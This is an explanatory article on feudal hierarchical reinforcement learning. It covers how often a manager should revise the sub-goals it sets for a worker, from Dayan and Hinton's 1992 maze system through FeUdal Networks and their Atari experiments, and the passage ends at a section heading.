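# Feudal Reinforcement Learning and Sub-goal Revision: When a Manager Should Change the Goals It Sets for a Worker

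## What a manager, a worker and a sub-goal are

Feudal reinforcement learning builds a learning agent in levels. A manager at the higher level chooses sub-goals, a worker at the lower level chooses actions to reach them, and both improve by trial and error. Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced the design in 1992 with a system that learned to find its way through a maze. Researchers have since applied it to simulated robots, physical robots and agents built on language models. Every such system needs a rule for how long a sub-goal lasts. The manager can keep it until the worker has finished, or replace it partway because of something the agent has just observed.

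### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns from the consequences of its actions. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, gives a short example. The agent is in state 65 and takes action 2, which brings a reward of 7 and leads to state 15. There it takes action 1, receives a reward of -4 and returns to state 65. It takes action 2 again, but this time it receives a reward of 5 and moves to state 44. It is normal for the same action in the same state to have different results. The standard theory assumes only that the probability of each result stays the same.

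Nobody tells the agent which action would have been best. It has to find a policy, meaning a rule that gives an action (or a probability for each action) in every state, and the policy should collect as much reward as possible in the long run. The usual definition of "long run" gives later rewards less weight. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

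r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. At γ = 0.9, a reward that comes ten steps later counts for about a third as much (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Kaelbling and colleagues offer three readings of γ: an interest rate, the probability of living another step, or a mathematical trick that keeps an infinite sum finite.

Two functions do most of the work. V(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s onwards if the agent follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the same quantity if the agent first takes action a and only then goes back to its policy. One equation links them:

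Q(s, a) = expected immediate reward + γ × expected V of the next state

An agent with the correct Q for the best policy could act perfectly by picking the action with the highest Q in each state. A manager can compare sub-goals in the same way. If the value of continuing with the current sub-goal falls below the value of choosing again, a trained manager has reason to switch, and a theorem from 1999 gives the conditions under which it can switch without doing worse.

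All this assumes that the state contains everything about the past that affects the future. This is called the Markov property, and a problem that has it is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Real sensors rarely provide that much information. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes the agent's observation from the hidden state of the world and treats the two as identical only as a simplification. For example, whether a door at the far end of a corridor is locked is part of the state of the world, but a robot cannot observe it from the lift. Revising sub-goals is useful only because the manager can learn something new along the way. If nothing were hidden or random and the worker never made mistakes, a good manager could choose all its sub-goals before setting off and lose nothing by never reconsidering them.

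### Two levels and two kinds of reward

A sub-goal can be a state to reach, a direction to move in or an instruction in words. The agent internally computes an intrinsic reward for the worker's progress towards the sub-goal, while the manager learns from the task's reward. For example, the worker in a delivery robot receives intrinsic reward for reaching a door that the manager set as the sub-goal, even though the robot has not yet delivered the parcel.

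In many current systems, the manager acts less often than the worker. In *S3* (2026), a paper on choosing stable sub-goals, the manager picks a sub-goal at steps 0, c, 2c and so on, and the worker acts at every step in between. The sub-goal is a displacement g, so from state s the worker should reach s + g. The number c is the holding period, which other papers write as k, H or P.

A manager that chooses a sub-goal only every c steps has fewer decisions that might deserve credit when a reward comes. If a task takes 500 steps and c is 10, there are 50 such decisions instead of 500. Exploration also improves. An agent that steps left or right at random along a line is typically about 10 cells from its start after 100 steps. If it holds each random direction for 10 steps, the distance is about 32 cells.

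Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discovering Temporal Structure* that a hierarchy may rule out the best policy, whereas a flat agent, which has one level and chooses every action directly, can always represent it. A hierarchical agent typically learns faster but reaches somewhat lower final performance.

### Options and choices that last many steps

The standard mathematics for a choice that lasts many steps comes from *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999). The paper defines an option as a behaviour with three parts: the set of states in which it may start, a policy for acting while it runs, and a termination condition β(s), the probability that it ends on arrival in state s. For example, an option for opening a door may start wherever there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it ends when the door is open.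 An ordinary action is an option that always ends after one step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) still uses these three parts.

A sub-goal with a holding period nearly fits this mould. The worker's way of pursuing the sub-goal is the option's policy, and the holding period supplies the ending. The trouble is that a rule based only on the current state cannot count to c. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow semi-Markov options, in which the policy and the ending may depend on everything since the option began, including the time elapsed. (A designer who wants to avoid the counter can end the option with probability 1/c at each step, which gives the same average length.)

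From the manager's side the task is now a semi-Markov decision process: an MDP in which each choice takes a variable number of steps. If an option runs for k steps and ends in state s′, its value is the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′)

The manager needs only the starting state, the final state, the discounted reward along the way and the time taken. Sutton and colleagues show that any MDP with a fixed set of options, each run to its end (call-and-return execution), is a semi-Markov decision process, so the usual planning and learning methods still apply. The condition that the options are fixed matters because a worker that is still learning keeps changing what each sub-goal leads to.

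Their example with four connected rooms shows that options can speed up planning but may not be enough on their own. The agent moves cell by cell on a grid, and each move goes in the wrong direction a third of the time. Eight options each lead from anywhere in a room to one of its doorways. The planner sweeps repeatedly over all the states and updates their values. With single moves, accurate values spread outwards from the goal by one cell per sweep. With the doorway options, they spread by one room per sweep, and two sweeps cover the whole grid when the goal is a doorway. When the goal is in the middle of a room, the planner also needs single moves to solve the task completely, because every doorway option ends at a doorway.

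### Four ways to time the manager's choices

A hypothetical robot has to take a parcel to an office across the building. The short route goes through an east door, and a longer one crosses a courtyard. The manager sets the sub-goal "far side of the east door", with a holding period of 10 steps. After the fourth step, the robot tries the handle and finds the door locked.

Under a fixed plan, the manager chooses all the sub-goals before the robot sets off, first the east door, then the stairs, then the office. The manager keeps to this sequence whatever the robot finds at the door, so if the door is locked, the robot waits there until somebody unlocks it or the episode ends. If a caretaker unlocks it half a minute later, the robot may arrive sooner than it would have through the courtyard.

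If the manager revises sub-goals at fixed intervals, as in *S3*, it can next change the sub-goal at step 10. The robot spends six more steps at a door it cannot open before the manager can send it to the courtyard.

An event can also trigger revision. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes event-triggered endings among the ways to terminate an option, and JARVIS-1, a Minecraft agent that Klissarov and colleagues describe, makes a new plan when feedback from the game signals an error. For the robot, the event is that the handle turned but the door did not open. The sub-goal then ends at once, so the robot loses no further steps. However, the designer has to list the events in advance, and may think of locked doors but not wet floors, which is one reason to keep a maximum duration as well.

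Finally, the manager can choose a sub-goal at every step. It then responds to the locked door as quickly as it would with the event trigger, but nobody has to define the event. The manager can also choose the same sub-goal again, as it presumably did with the east door after each of the first three steps, when there was nothing to respond to.

The last two regimes and the fixed interval lie on a continuum. Klissarov and colleagues describe a parameter for the number of steps between checks on whether the current option should continue. A value of 1 gives a fresh decision at every step, and a value equal to the option's full length gives call-and-return.

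If the robot is equally likely to find the locked door after any of the c steps in a holding period, it waits an average of (c−1)/2 steps before the manager can change the sub-goal. This is because the remaining wait is c−1, c−2, … or 0 steps with equal probability. The average is 4.5 steps for a period of 10, 49.5 for a period of 100, and 0 for a period of 1. It may not hold if some steps are more likely than others. For example, if the manager always sets this sub-goal when the robot is four steps from the door, the wait is always c−4 steps.

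For this reason alone c should be 1, so the case for longer periods must rest on the burden of choosing. Part of that burden is computation. Each choice may require a pass through a large network, a search over possible futures or long reasoning by a language model, and a longer period spreads that computation over more steps. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) calls this burden the deliberation cost.

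A rough calculation shows how often the manager should choose a sub-goal. Suppose it chooses every c steps, something goes wrong on a fraction p of steps, and each choice causes the same loss as d steps of delay. The loss per step is then about d/c from choosing plus p(c−1)/2 from waiting for the next choice. This total is smallest near c = √(2d/p). If d = 1, the best period is about 20 steps when something goes wrong once in 200 steps, and about 40 when it goes wrong once in 800.

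That calculation leaves out learning, where frequent choice causes other problems. With c = 1, the manager again makes 500 decisions in a 500-step task, and the benefit for exploration is lost. If its estimates are noisy and the two routes look about equally good, it may send the robot back and forth between them, so the worker gets little practice at reaching any sub-goal. Klissarov and colleagues add that when options are still being learned, an agent free to interrupt them may learn to end every one after a single step, which reduces the hierarchy to a flat agent.

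### What does not count as revision

From here on, sub-goal revision means the manager replaces the current sub-goal during a task because of something the agent has observed. Three other processes look similar.

A manager's policy can change between episodes as it learns. After a week of deliveries, the manager may have learned that the east door is locked in the evenings, so it makes the courtyard the first sub-goal on evening runs. It may still keep to a fixed plan within each run.

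Relabelling changes the sub-goal recorded in stored experience so that old data suit the current worker, but it does not change what the worker did. *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (2026) uses separate notation for the sub-goal the manager originally chose and the label that best explains the recorded actions.

In the same paper, when a sub-goal is a displacement, the agent has to update it as it moves. After one metre, "three metres ahead" becomes "two metres ahead". The updated sub-goal is g + φ(s) − φ(s′), where φ(s) and φ(s′) are the robot's positions before and after the step. This is not revision either, because the destination stays the same even though the number changes at every step.

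The worker's reaction to what it observes is the change most easily mistaken for sub-goal revision. The worker's policy takes in the state at every step, so the worker can steer around a trolley in the corridor, slow down on a ramp or try the handle a second time while the sub-goal stays the same. How well this works depends on the worker's training. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a stuck door that opens only with an unusual push and jiggle. A rigid door-opening skill may fail there, while a more flexible low-level policy could succeed without any new instruction from the manager. If the door is locked, however, no way of handling the knob will open it.

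If a system that revises its sub-goals beats one that plays back a fixed list of motor commands, the gain may come entirely from the worker's response to feedback. A test of revision needs to use the same responsive worker in both systems and vary only when the manager chooses sub-goals.

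## The first feudal system and its maze experiment

Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1992) was an attempt to speed up Q-learning, a method that Watkins had introduced in his thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989). A Q-learning agent keeps a table with an estimate of Q(s, a) for every state and action. After each step, it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′))

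Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets how much the entry changes. Learning is slow in a large maze if the only reward is at the goal. The agent wanders at random until it first reaches the goal, and even then only the entry for the last move changes. The entry for the move before that does not change until the agent makes that move again.

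A manager can help by sending the agent to another part of the maze without making it explore every cell on the way. AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024) credits Dayan and Hinton with the first idea for hierarchical reinforcement learning, but they cite earlier work by Hinton and by Watkins on systems in which one level sets tasks for another.

Feudal reinforcement learning is named after the chain of command in a fiefdom. The hierarchy can have any number of levels, and each manager sets the tasks and rewards of the level directly below. A manager in the middle, which Dayan and Hinton call a sub-manager, is therefore also a worker for the level above. In principle, a manager could also choose which sub-manager to use, as in a system Satinder Singh had studied. In the maze, the agent's position determines the sub-manager, so the manager chooses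 only the task.

### Reward hiding and information hiding

Under reward hiding, a sub-manager receives reward for carrying out its manager's command, whether or not this helps the manager achieve its own goal. Suppose the delivery robot's manager has to get it to the office and sets the east door as the sub-goal. The worker is rewarded for reaching the door even if that is the wrong way to the office. If it reaches the office through the courtyard instead, it receives nothing, even though the manager's own goal has been achieved.

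Reward hiding helps because most of the manager's commands are bad early in training. The worker can become good at reaching doors before the robot has ever delivered a parcel. Hinton had already made this argument in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, which first appeared as a report in 1987. Learning to reach a sub-goal can be useful on other occasions even if setting it this time was a mistake, so credit for setting a sub-goal can be separate from credit for reaching it. A year earlier, *Learning in Massively Parallel Nets* (Hinton, 1986) had described sub-goals as reinforcement schedules that modules at one level set up for modules at the next level down.

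A parallel project that Dayan and Hinton mention provides some experimental support for the rule. In *Reinforcement Control with Hierarchical Backpropagated Adaptive Critics*, a manuscript dated March 1990, Jameson trained a two-level controller to balance a pole on a simulated cart and keep the cart near the middle of its track. The high level set a target angle for the pole, and the low level chose the force on the cart. When the low level's reward depended on matching the target angle, nine out of ten runs succeeded, compared with six out of thirty for a single-level controller.

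Jameson also tried giving both levels the same reward from the task. The low level then gradually learned to ignore the target, since nothing in its reward depended on it. An extra training term forced it to respond to the high level's signal in some way, but only five of fifteen runs then found a solution. This is one small task, but it shows how a hierarchy can stop working when the worker has no reason to follow commands. (Later feudal networks soften the rule by giving the worker a share of the task's reward as well.)

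Information hiding works in both directions. A sub-manager cannot observe the task its manager received from above, and the level above cannot observe which commands the manager used to carry out that task. Each manager observes the state only in the detail its own choices require. It still needs a way to tell whether the level below has carried out a command, and a measure of the cost of doing so.

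Hiding information keeps the tables small. In a maze of 32 by 32 cells, a flat agent with four moves needs a table with 4,096 entries. A manager that sees only which quarter of the maze the agent is in, and has five possible commands, needs only 20 entries.

### From a command to a step

Dayan and Hinton explain the algorithm using an 8 by 8 grid of cells with a U-shaped barrier. The agent has to find a goal whose position it does not know at the start. They divide the grid into four quarters, each quarter into four blocks, and each block into four cells. One manager covers the whole maze, and each quarter and each block has its own manager, for a total of 21 managers.

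There are five commands. N, S, E and W send the agent to the neighbouring region of the same size in that direction. The fifth, \*, makes it search for the goal inside its current region. The task for the whole maze is always \*, because the maze has no neighbouring region. At the level of single cells, only the four moves are possible, because a cell has no interior to search.

Suppose the agent is in one of the northern quarters and the top manager chooses S. The manager of that quarter then has to get the agent across the southern border. For each of N, S, E and W, it has a Q value that estimates the length of the path to either of the two blocks just beyond the border. The barrier is in the way, so the manager chooses E. The manager of the agent's current block then picks a move that should take the agent out of the block to the east, and the agent makes that move.

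Each Q value therefore depends on the agent's position at the next finer grain, the command from above and the choice under consideration, so the same position has different values under S and under E. This also lets commands acquire meaning through learning. S starts as an arbitrary label, and the quarter's manager learns which choices bring reward when that label is present.

Every level chooses partly at random, using a softmax rule that gives better options a higher probability. The agent's behaviour is a mixture over the possible commands:

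P(move) = sum over commands of P(command) × P(move | command)

For example, suppose a manager chooses S with probability 0.8 and E with probability 0.2. If the level below steps south with probability 0.9 under S and 0.1 under E, the agent steps south with probability 0.74.

After each move, the system checks at which levels the agent has entered a new region. A step inside a block changes only the cell, while a step across the middle of the maze changes the cell, the block and the quarter. At each level where the region changed, the system updates the Q value according to the length of the path at that level, but only if all the levels below did what their managers ordered.

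In the example, the agent might go south out of its block, despite the order to go east, and happen to cross into the southern quarter. This satisfies the top manager's command, but the block's manager did not carry out the command it was given, so it receives no reward and the top manager does not update its estimate. Dayan and Hinton want each level to learn only from "the honest labour of sub-managers". If lucky crossings counted, the top manager's estimate for S would include results that the quarter's manager could not reproduce by giving commands.

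The rule also affects the order in which the levels learn. At first the lower levels rarely carry out their managers' commands, so the upper levels have almost nothing to learn from, and the lower levels learn first. Once the lower levels start carrying out commands, the upper levels learn quickly because they have few regions to consider. Their commands then guide learning at the lower levels.

### When a command ends

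A manager regains control only when the state changes at its own level. For the manager of a quarter, this happens when the agent enters a different block, whether or not the manager intended that block. If the manager commanded E and the agent leaves to the south, the manager chooses again from the new position. The first feudal system therefore already revised its sub-goals in response to state changes rather than after a fixed period. In a 32 by 32 maze, a command to leave a quarter could last one step or dozens, depending on where the agent was and how well the lower levels had learned.

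However, the manager regains control only when the worker changes region. If the delivery robot finds the east door locked, it is still in the same corridor, so the command stays in force until the robot happens to leave some other way.

A mistaken \* is worse. If the goal is outside the region, a worker that carries out the command perfectly will search forever. Dayan and Hinton write in their own copy of the paper, though not in the published conference version, that the system needs a time-out for impossible tasks such as this one, but they do not give its length. The better the worker follows commands, the more the system depends on that time-out, because the worker less often leaves the region by accident and returns control to the manager.

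Jameson's controller set sub-goals on a fixed schedule. The low level acted 50 times a second, and the high level set a new target angle every 40 steps, or 0.8 seconds. Any interval from 10 to 50 steps worked in most of the examples. Jameson also gives an early argument for holding a sub-goal. The low level has to predict its future reward, which depends on future targets it cannot predict. If the target stays constant for many steps, a prediction that assumes no change is roughly right most of the time.

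Another system from the same period, described in Kaelbling's *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, recomputed its sub-goal after every step. It divided a grid into regions, each around a landmark, and the sub-goal was the next landmark on the way to the goal. Kaelbling chose this design because a move in the experiment reached the intended square only a fifth of the time, so the agent could not rely on a fixed route.

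The best landmark depends only on which regions the agent and the goal are in. If the agent always chose the best one, the landmark would change only when the agent entered a new region (or the goal moved, or the system revised its distance estimates), much as under Dayan and Hinton's rule. In the experiment, however, the choice of landmark was partly random, so the agent could switch landmarks without any of these changes.

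Over ten runs of 20,000 steps, Kaelbling's hierarchical agent reached goals faster than the non-hierarchical version at first, but slightly more slowly by the end. Kaelbling attributes the final gap partly to the agent having to follow the landmarks, and perhaps to random exploration at two levels instead of one. The experiment did not compare different times for changing the landmark.

### Results in the 32 by 32 maze

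For their main experiment, Dayan and Hinton compared the feudal system with ordinary one-step Q-learning in a similar maze of 32 by 32 cells. They measured the average number of steps to the goal from all starting cells, at various points over about 500 training iterations.

The feudal system was slower at first because many moves did not carry out any higher-level command, and the system had to learn which commands were impossible and where it was pointless to search. After a while, it learned to reach the goal much faster than the flat agent. Dayan and Hinton attribute this to exploration, because once a high-level manager favours part of the maze, it can send the agent there with a few large moves. In tests on mazes of other sizes, the more complex the task was, the fewer iterations it took for better exploration to outweigh the wasted moves.

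They then moved the goal and let both systems continue learning. The pattern was similar. The feudal system was slow to stop searching the old location, but then explored efficiently because its low-level Q values for moving between regions were still correct. It had even learned large moves that were useless for reaching the original goal. The flat agent's Q table was specific to the original goal, so much of it had to change.

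Moving the goal tested relearning. Both systems had many more iterations to adjust, so the result does not measure how well a manager responds to a surprise in the middle of a run. Measuring that would have required blocking a route or moving the goal while the agent was on its way, then counting the steps until the manager gave a better command.

The comparison with the flat agent also cannot isolate the effect of returning control to managers when an event occurs, because the feudal system had more levels, a different rule for when to learn and a different way of exploring. A version whose managers chose every ten steps might have done just as well. Dayan and Hinton advise caution because they made little effort to tune the learning parameters. Better settings for either system could have changed when the feudal system overtook the flat one, or whether it did.

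### Wasted learning, detours and a coarse view

The feudal system can waste a lot of effort, since each sub-manager has to learn every task its manager might set, including useless ones. Dayan and Hinton therefore expect the design to be more useful where tasks change, because a skill that is useless now may be needed later.

In a student project, *Using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning to Balance Conflicting Sub-Problems*, Robertson (2005) adapted the method to a simulated creature that had to find food and water, rest and repair its shelter. The state had seven variables, and splitting each in half gave 128 regions. There was no equivalent of north or south, so each command named the region to reach. This required 16,384 workers, one for each pair of region and command, with about 29 million table entries between them, while the flat agent needed only 225,000.

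Many of the commands were impossible, and the feudal version did far worse than the flat one. A time-out of 5 steps gave slightly better results than one of 50, but both were poor. Robertson had to change the algorithm considerably, so these results are weak evidence against the original. They do suggest the maze was a favourable case, because a grid has a small set of sensible commands.

The division into regions can also cause detours. After training on the 8 by 8 maze, the feudal system's moves were mostly correct, except on one side of the barrier. In one cell next to the border between two quarters, it preferred to go north, although the better route was south across the border. It was following a good route through the regions, which is not always a good route through the individual cells.

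Information hiding also rules out some shortcuts, because a sub-manager with access to the task given to its own manager could sometimes bypass that manager. But if every level had access to all the commands above it, the tables would grow quickly. With five commands per level, a sub-manager four levels below the top might have to distinguish 5⁴ = 625 combinations instead of 5 commands. In the extreme, every sub-manager would face a problem as large as the original one.

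Dayan and Hinton are more worried that the task may not be Markov at the higher levels. Suppose a barrier divides one quarter of the maze. From one side of it, the agent can reach the southern border in three steps, but from the other it must take a long detour through the quarter to the east. The top manager sees the same quarter in both cases. The right command is S on one side and E on the other, so no single entry in the manager's table can be right for both. In some mazes this could make the problem insoluble. Later theoretical work examines what a manager loses by observing so coarsely.

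Dayan and Hinton suggest detecting such cases and dividing those regions more finely. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an algorithm called PartiGame that does this by splitting a group of cells when they are too coarse for the agent to get past an obstacle, but it works only in deterministic environments. In a feudal system, finer regions would also let the manager revise its commands more often, since it regains control whenever the agent enters a new region. However, they would require a larger table and more decisions to learn.

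Dayan and Hinton did not prove that learning converges when every level learns at once. *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Manenti and Iannelli, 2025) proves this for a different, two-level form of feudal Q-learning in which the manager chooses at fixed intervals.

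## FeUdal Networks: a neural manager and worker trained together

Dayan and Hinton's tables and hand-drawn regions are impractical for an agent that observes a video-game screen, because there are too many possible screens for a table and no obvious way to group them into regions. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017) therefore built the manager and the worker as neural networks. The manager learns the space in which it sets sub-goals, so nobody has to list them in advance.

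A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time along a gradient, the direction that most increases some measure of success. The manager and worker train at the same time on the same experience, but each has its own measure of success.

### From the screen to an action

At every step, a perception network shared by the manager and worker reduces the screen image to a list of 256 numbers, z. The manager passes z through one more layer to get its own description of the situation, the latent state s. Training, rather than the designer, determines what these numbers represent.

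The manager then feeds s into a recurrent network, which has a memory that carries over from one step to the next. The output is a vector ĝ, and dividing it by its own length gives the goal:

g = ĝ / |ĝ|

Every goal therefore has length 1 and specifies only a direction in which the latent state should change. Like an instruction to walk ahead with no distance given, such a goal has no end point, so the worker can never finish it. The goal stays relevant until later goals from the manager replace it.

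The worker adds up the last c goals, with c = 10 in the experiments, and a linear map φ compresses the sum to 16 numbers:

w = φ(sum of the last c goals)

Meanwhile, the worker's own recurrent network reads z and produces a matrix U with one row of 16 numbers for each possible action. Multiplying a row by w gives the score of that action, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

π = softmax(Uw)

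The map φ has no constant term. If it had one, training could have shrunk the rest of φ to zero and given the worker the same w whatever goal the manager set. Something similar happened in Jameson's pole-balancing controller, where the low level learned to ignore its target.

### How the manager learns

The manager learns from the task's reward alone. Its internal critic estimates V for the current situation, and the advantage A is the discounted reward that actually followed minus this estimate. The manager changes its weights in the direction

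A × ∇ cos(s(t+c) − s(t), g(t))

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the manager's weights. The cosine compares the goal with the change in the latent state over the next c steps. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose the latent state has only two numbers and goes from (2, 1) to (5, 5) in ten steps. The change is (3, 4), which has length 5. If the goal was (1, 0), the cosine is

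(3 × 1 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 1) = 0.6

so the agent went 53° away from the direction the manager asked for. If the advantage is 2, the update turns the goal towards the direction the agent actually took. If the goal's angle were the only weight and the learning rate were 0.1, the goal would turn by 0.1 × 2 × sin 53° = 0.16 radians, or about 9°, and the cosine would rise to 0.72. With an advantage of −2, it would turn 9° the other way and the cosine would fall to 0.46.

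The manager therefore learns from where the agent went, even if the worker did not follow the manager's goal. In Dayan and Hinton's maze, the upper level learned nothing from a lucky crossing if its sub-managers had not carried out its command. In FeUdal Networks, if the worker moves in a different direction from the one the manager set and the result is good, the manager becomes more likely to set that direction next time.

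Vezhnevets and colleagues justify the update by treating the manager as if it chose the state the agent will be in c steps later. An ordinary policy-gradient method multiplies the advantage by the gradient of the log-probability of what the agent did. If the probability of moving in a given direction is proportional to e raised to the cosine (a von Mises–Fisher distribution), its logarithm is the cosine plus a constant, which gives exactly the update above. An untrained worker does not behave this way, but its intrinsic reward gradually makes the assumption more accurate. The derivation also assumes that the worker follows each goal for a fixed c steps, but in the actual system the goals overlap, so the update is an approximation even with a well-trained worker.

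### How the worker learns

The worker's intrinsic reward at step t is

(1/c) × the sum, for i = 1 to c, of cos(s(t) − s(t−i), g(t−i))

The worker's intrinsic reward is based on comparing each of the last ten goals with the change in the latent state since the manager set that goal. In the example, the goal (1, 0) adds 0.6/10 = 0.06 to this reward at the end of the ten steps. The length of the change makes no difference, so a move of (0.3, 0.4) would add the same 0.06.

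The worker maximises the discounted sum of R + αRᴵ, where R is the task's reward, Rᴵ is the intrinsic reward and α is a number between 0 and 1. Giving the worker the task's reward relaxes Dayan and Hinton's rule of reward hiding. The two levels can use different discount factors, so the manager can give more weight to distant rewards while the worker concentrates on the next few seconds.

Vezhnevets and colleagues let no gradient pass from the worker to the manager. If everything were trained as one network, with a gradient running from the worker's actions back through the goal, training could adjust the goal in whatever way improved the worker's next action. The goal would no longer have to stand for a direction in the latent space, and a reward for moving in that direction would make little sense. Vezhnevets and colleagues also treat the latent states in the manager's cosine as fixed,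 because otherwise the manager could raise the cosine by changing how it represents the states, without choosing better goals.

FeUdal Networks uses directions rather than absolute positions as goals because a worker can more reliably shift the latent state in a given direction than move it to an arbitrary point. The same direction can also be useful in many places. In Seaquest, where the player controls a submarine with limited oxygen, "up for air" makes sense almost anywhere on the screen.

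### A new goal at every step

The manager produces a new goal at every step. The worker's instructions are based on the sum of the last ten goals, so they change gradually. Vezhnevets and colleagues describe the manager as working at a lower temporal resolution than the worker, which can wrongly suggest that it holds each goal fixed for ten steps.

Suppose the manager has set the goal to east, (1, 0), for a long time and then switches to north, (0, 1). One step later, the worker's sum contains nine goals pointing east and one pointing north, so it points 6° north of east. It has turned 23° after three steps, 45° after five and the full 90° after ten. If the manager switches from east to west instead, the two sets of goals cancel out after five steps, so w is zero and every action is equally likely. After that, the sum points west.

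A FeUdal manager revises its goal at every step, but the summed goal changes gradually. If the delivery robot finds the east door locked, a manager that chooses every ten steps keeps sending it there for another 4.5 steps on average. A FeUdal manager can respond at the next step, but the summed goal takes five steps to get halfway through a right-angle turn. The delays are about the same, although only the first depends on how far into the ten steps the robot finds the door locked. Summing also gives the worker some protection from the manager's mistakes, since a single bad goal at right angles to the other nine turns the sum by only 6°.

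The manager's memory also changes slowly because its recurrent network is a dilated LSTM. An LSTM is a common recurrent network designed to keep information for many steps. The dilated version divides its memory into ten groups and updates one per step, in rotation. Each group changes only once every ten steps, so information lasts longer. This also helps training, because a gradient that goes back 400 steps passes through only 40 updates of any one group. In effect, the system has ten slow managers that share weights and take turns setting a goal. *HERAKLES* (2025), a study of language-model agents, re-implemented the system as a baseline and kept both the worker's goal horizon and the dilation at 10.

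*When to Re-Plan* (2026), which applies feudal ideas to reasoning inside a neural network, argues that a manager that issues a new goal at every step is "functionally not a manager". FeUdal Networks are a counterexample if "issues" is taken literally, because their manager does set a new goal at every step. Each goal affects the worker for ten steps, so the manager can still commit the worker to a direction for much longer than one step.

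### Montezuma's Revenge and other games

The experiments used Atari games and 3D mazes. The main baseline was a flat agent with an ordinary LSTM, which had about as many weights as FeUdal Networks and used the same training algorithm. Vezhnevets and colleagues ran 100 experiments with randomly chosen settings for each method and plotted the average of the best five. The results therefore show what each method could do with good settings, but not how often it worked.

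In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores underground rooms full of traps, and rewards are rare. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) estimates that reaching the first key takes about 70 decisions. The flat agent needed more than 300 million steps to solve the first room, which is worth 400 points, and did not get much further until about 900 million. The feudal agent solved the room in under 200 million steps, then visited several others and scored up to 2,600 points.

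To find out what the goals represented, Vezhnevets and colleagues checked which later state best matched the direction of each goal in the first room. The most common matches included the ladder and the key. Earlier researchers had specified roughly the same places as sub-goals by hand, but the agent found them without help.

The feudal agent was clearly better than the flat agent on Ms. Pac-Man, Amidar and Gravitar, which require planning far ahead, and on Frostbite it scored seven times as much as the best flat agent. Every flat agent failed completely on Enduro, a racing game in which the player has to accelerate and steer for a long time before the first reward. The two designs did equally well on Hero and Space Invaders. The flat agent won on Alien, Seaquest and Breakout, and on the last two it did best with a lower discount factor. Vezhnevets and colleagues conclude that distant rewards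 matter little in those two games, so an agent does better by pursuing immediate ones.

"FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning" also compares its agent's scores with published results for option-critic, a system that learns options and when to end them. The feudal agent scored over 20 times as much on Asterix, more than three times as much on Zaxxon, twice as much on Ms. Pac-Man and about the same on Seaquest. However, this comparison is weak evidence for feudal goals because the two systems used different training algorithms. Option-critic scored about as well as a flat agent trained with the older DQN algorithm, and the flat baseline for FeUdal Networks was already much stronger than DQN.

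The 3D mazes tested memory. In the water maze, the agent must find a hidden platform in a round pool. The platform stays in the same place for the whole episode, but the agent starts each attempt from a random position. The feudal agent searched various places on its first attempt. On later attempts, it circled the pool at the platform's distance from the centre until it found the platform. The flat agent circled at roughly the same radius wherever the platform was, which suggests it did not use its memory. The feudal agent also learned faster and collected more reward in the other memory tasks. In one, it had to remember which of two objects gave a reward, and in another, it had to choose the object it had not just seen.

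A transfer experiment is more relevant to the holding period. Atari agents usually repeat each action for four frames. Vezhnevets and colleagues trained a feudal agent this way, then removed the repeats and continued training. They also multiplied c and the dilation by four, so a goal still covered the same amount of game time, about two-thirds of a second. The transferred agent learned faster than a feudal agent trained from scratch and faster than either version of the flat agent. What the manager had learned about useful directions apparently remained useful when each action lasted for less time, as long as the designer adjusted the horizon to match.

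### Which parts of the design mattered

Vezhnevets and colleagues removed or replaced one part of the system at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The manager learns from the worker's gradient, with no intrinsic reward | Much worse |
| An ordinary policy gradient trains the manager | Much worse |
| Goals are absolute positions | Much worse |
| The worker receives only intrinsic reward | Better than the three changes above, but worse than the full system |
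| c = 1 | Worse, but a smaller loss than from the other changes |
| The manager's LSTM has no dilation | Complete failure |

FeUdal Networks still worked fairly well with c = 1, which is surprising if the point of a manager is to commit to a goal. The same c appears in the worker's sum of goals, the manager's update and the intrinsic reward, so setting it to 1 removes the smoothing over ten goals and makes the manager predict only one step ahead. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest that the manager can pass on something useful about the task even at this resolution.

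The complete failure without dilation suggests that the manager's slow memory mattered more than the worker's slowly changing instructions. But dilation was not enough by itself, since a flat agent with a dilated LSTM generally did worse than both the feudal agent and the ordinary flat agent.

The experiment with intrinsic reward alone, which is the closest to Dayan and Hinton's original rule, showed that the worker benefited from also receiving the task's reward. The best balance between the two rewards depended on the game. Scores on Gravitar and Amidar rose clearly with the weight α, but the best weight on some other games was less than 1.

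None of these experiments held the goal fixed for ten steps, so the published results don't show whether continuous revision helps. A direct test would compare the full system with an otherwise identical one whose manager chooses a goal only at steps 0, 10, 20 and so on. The results do show that a manager with a separate learning signal and a slow memory can set a goal at every step without the hierarchy collapsing, as hierarchies of learned options often do.

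### Later results on the same games

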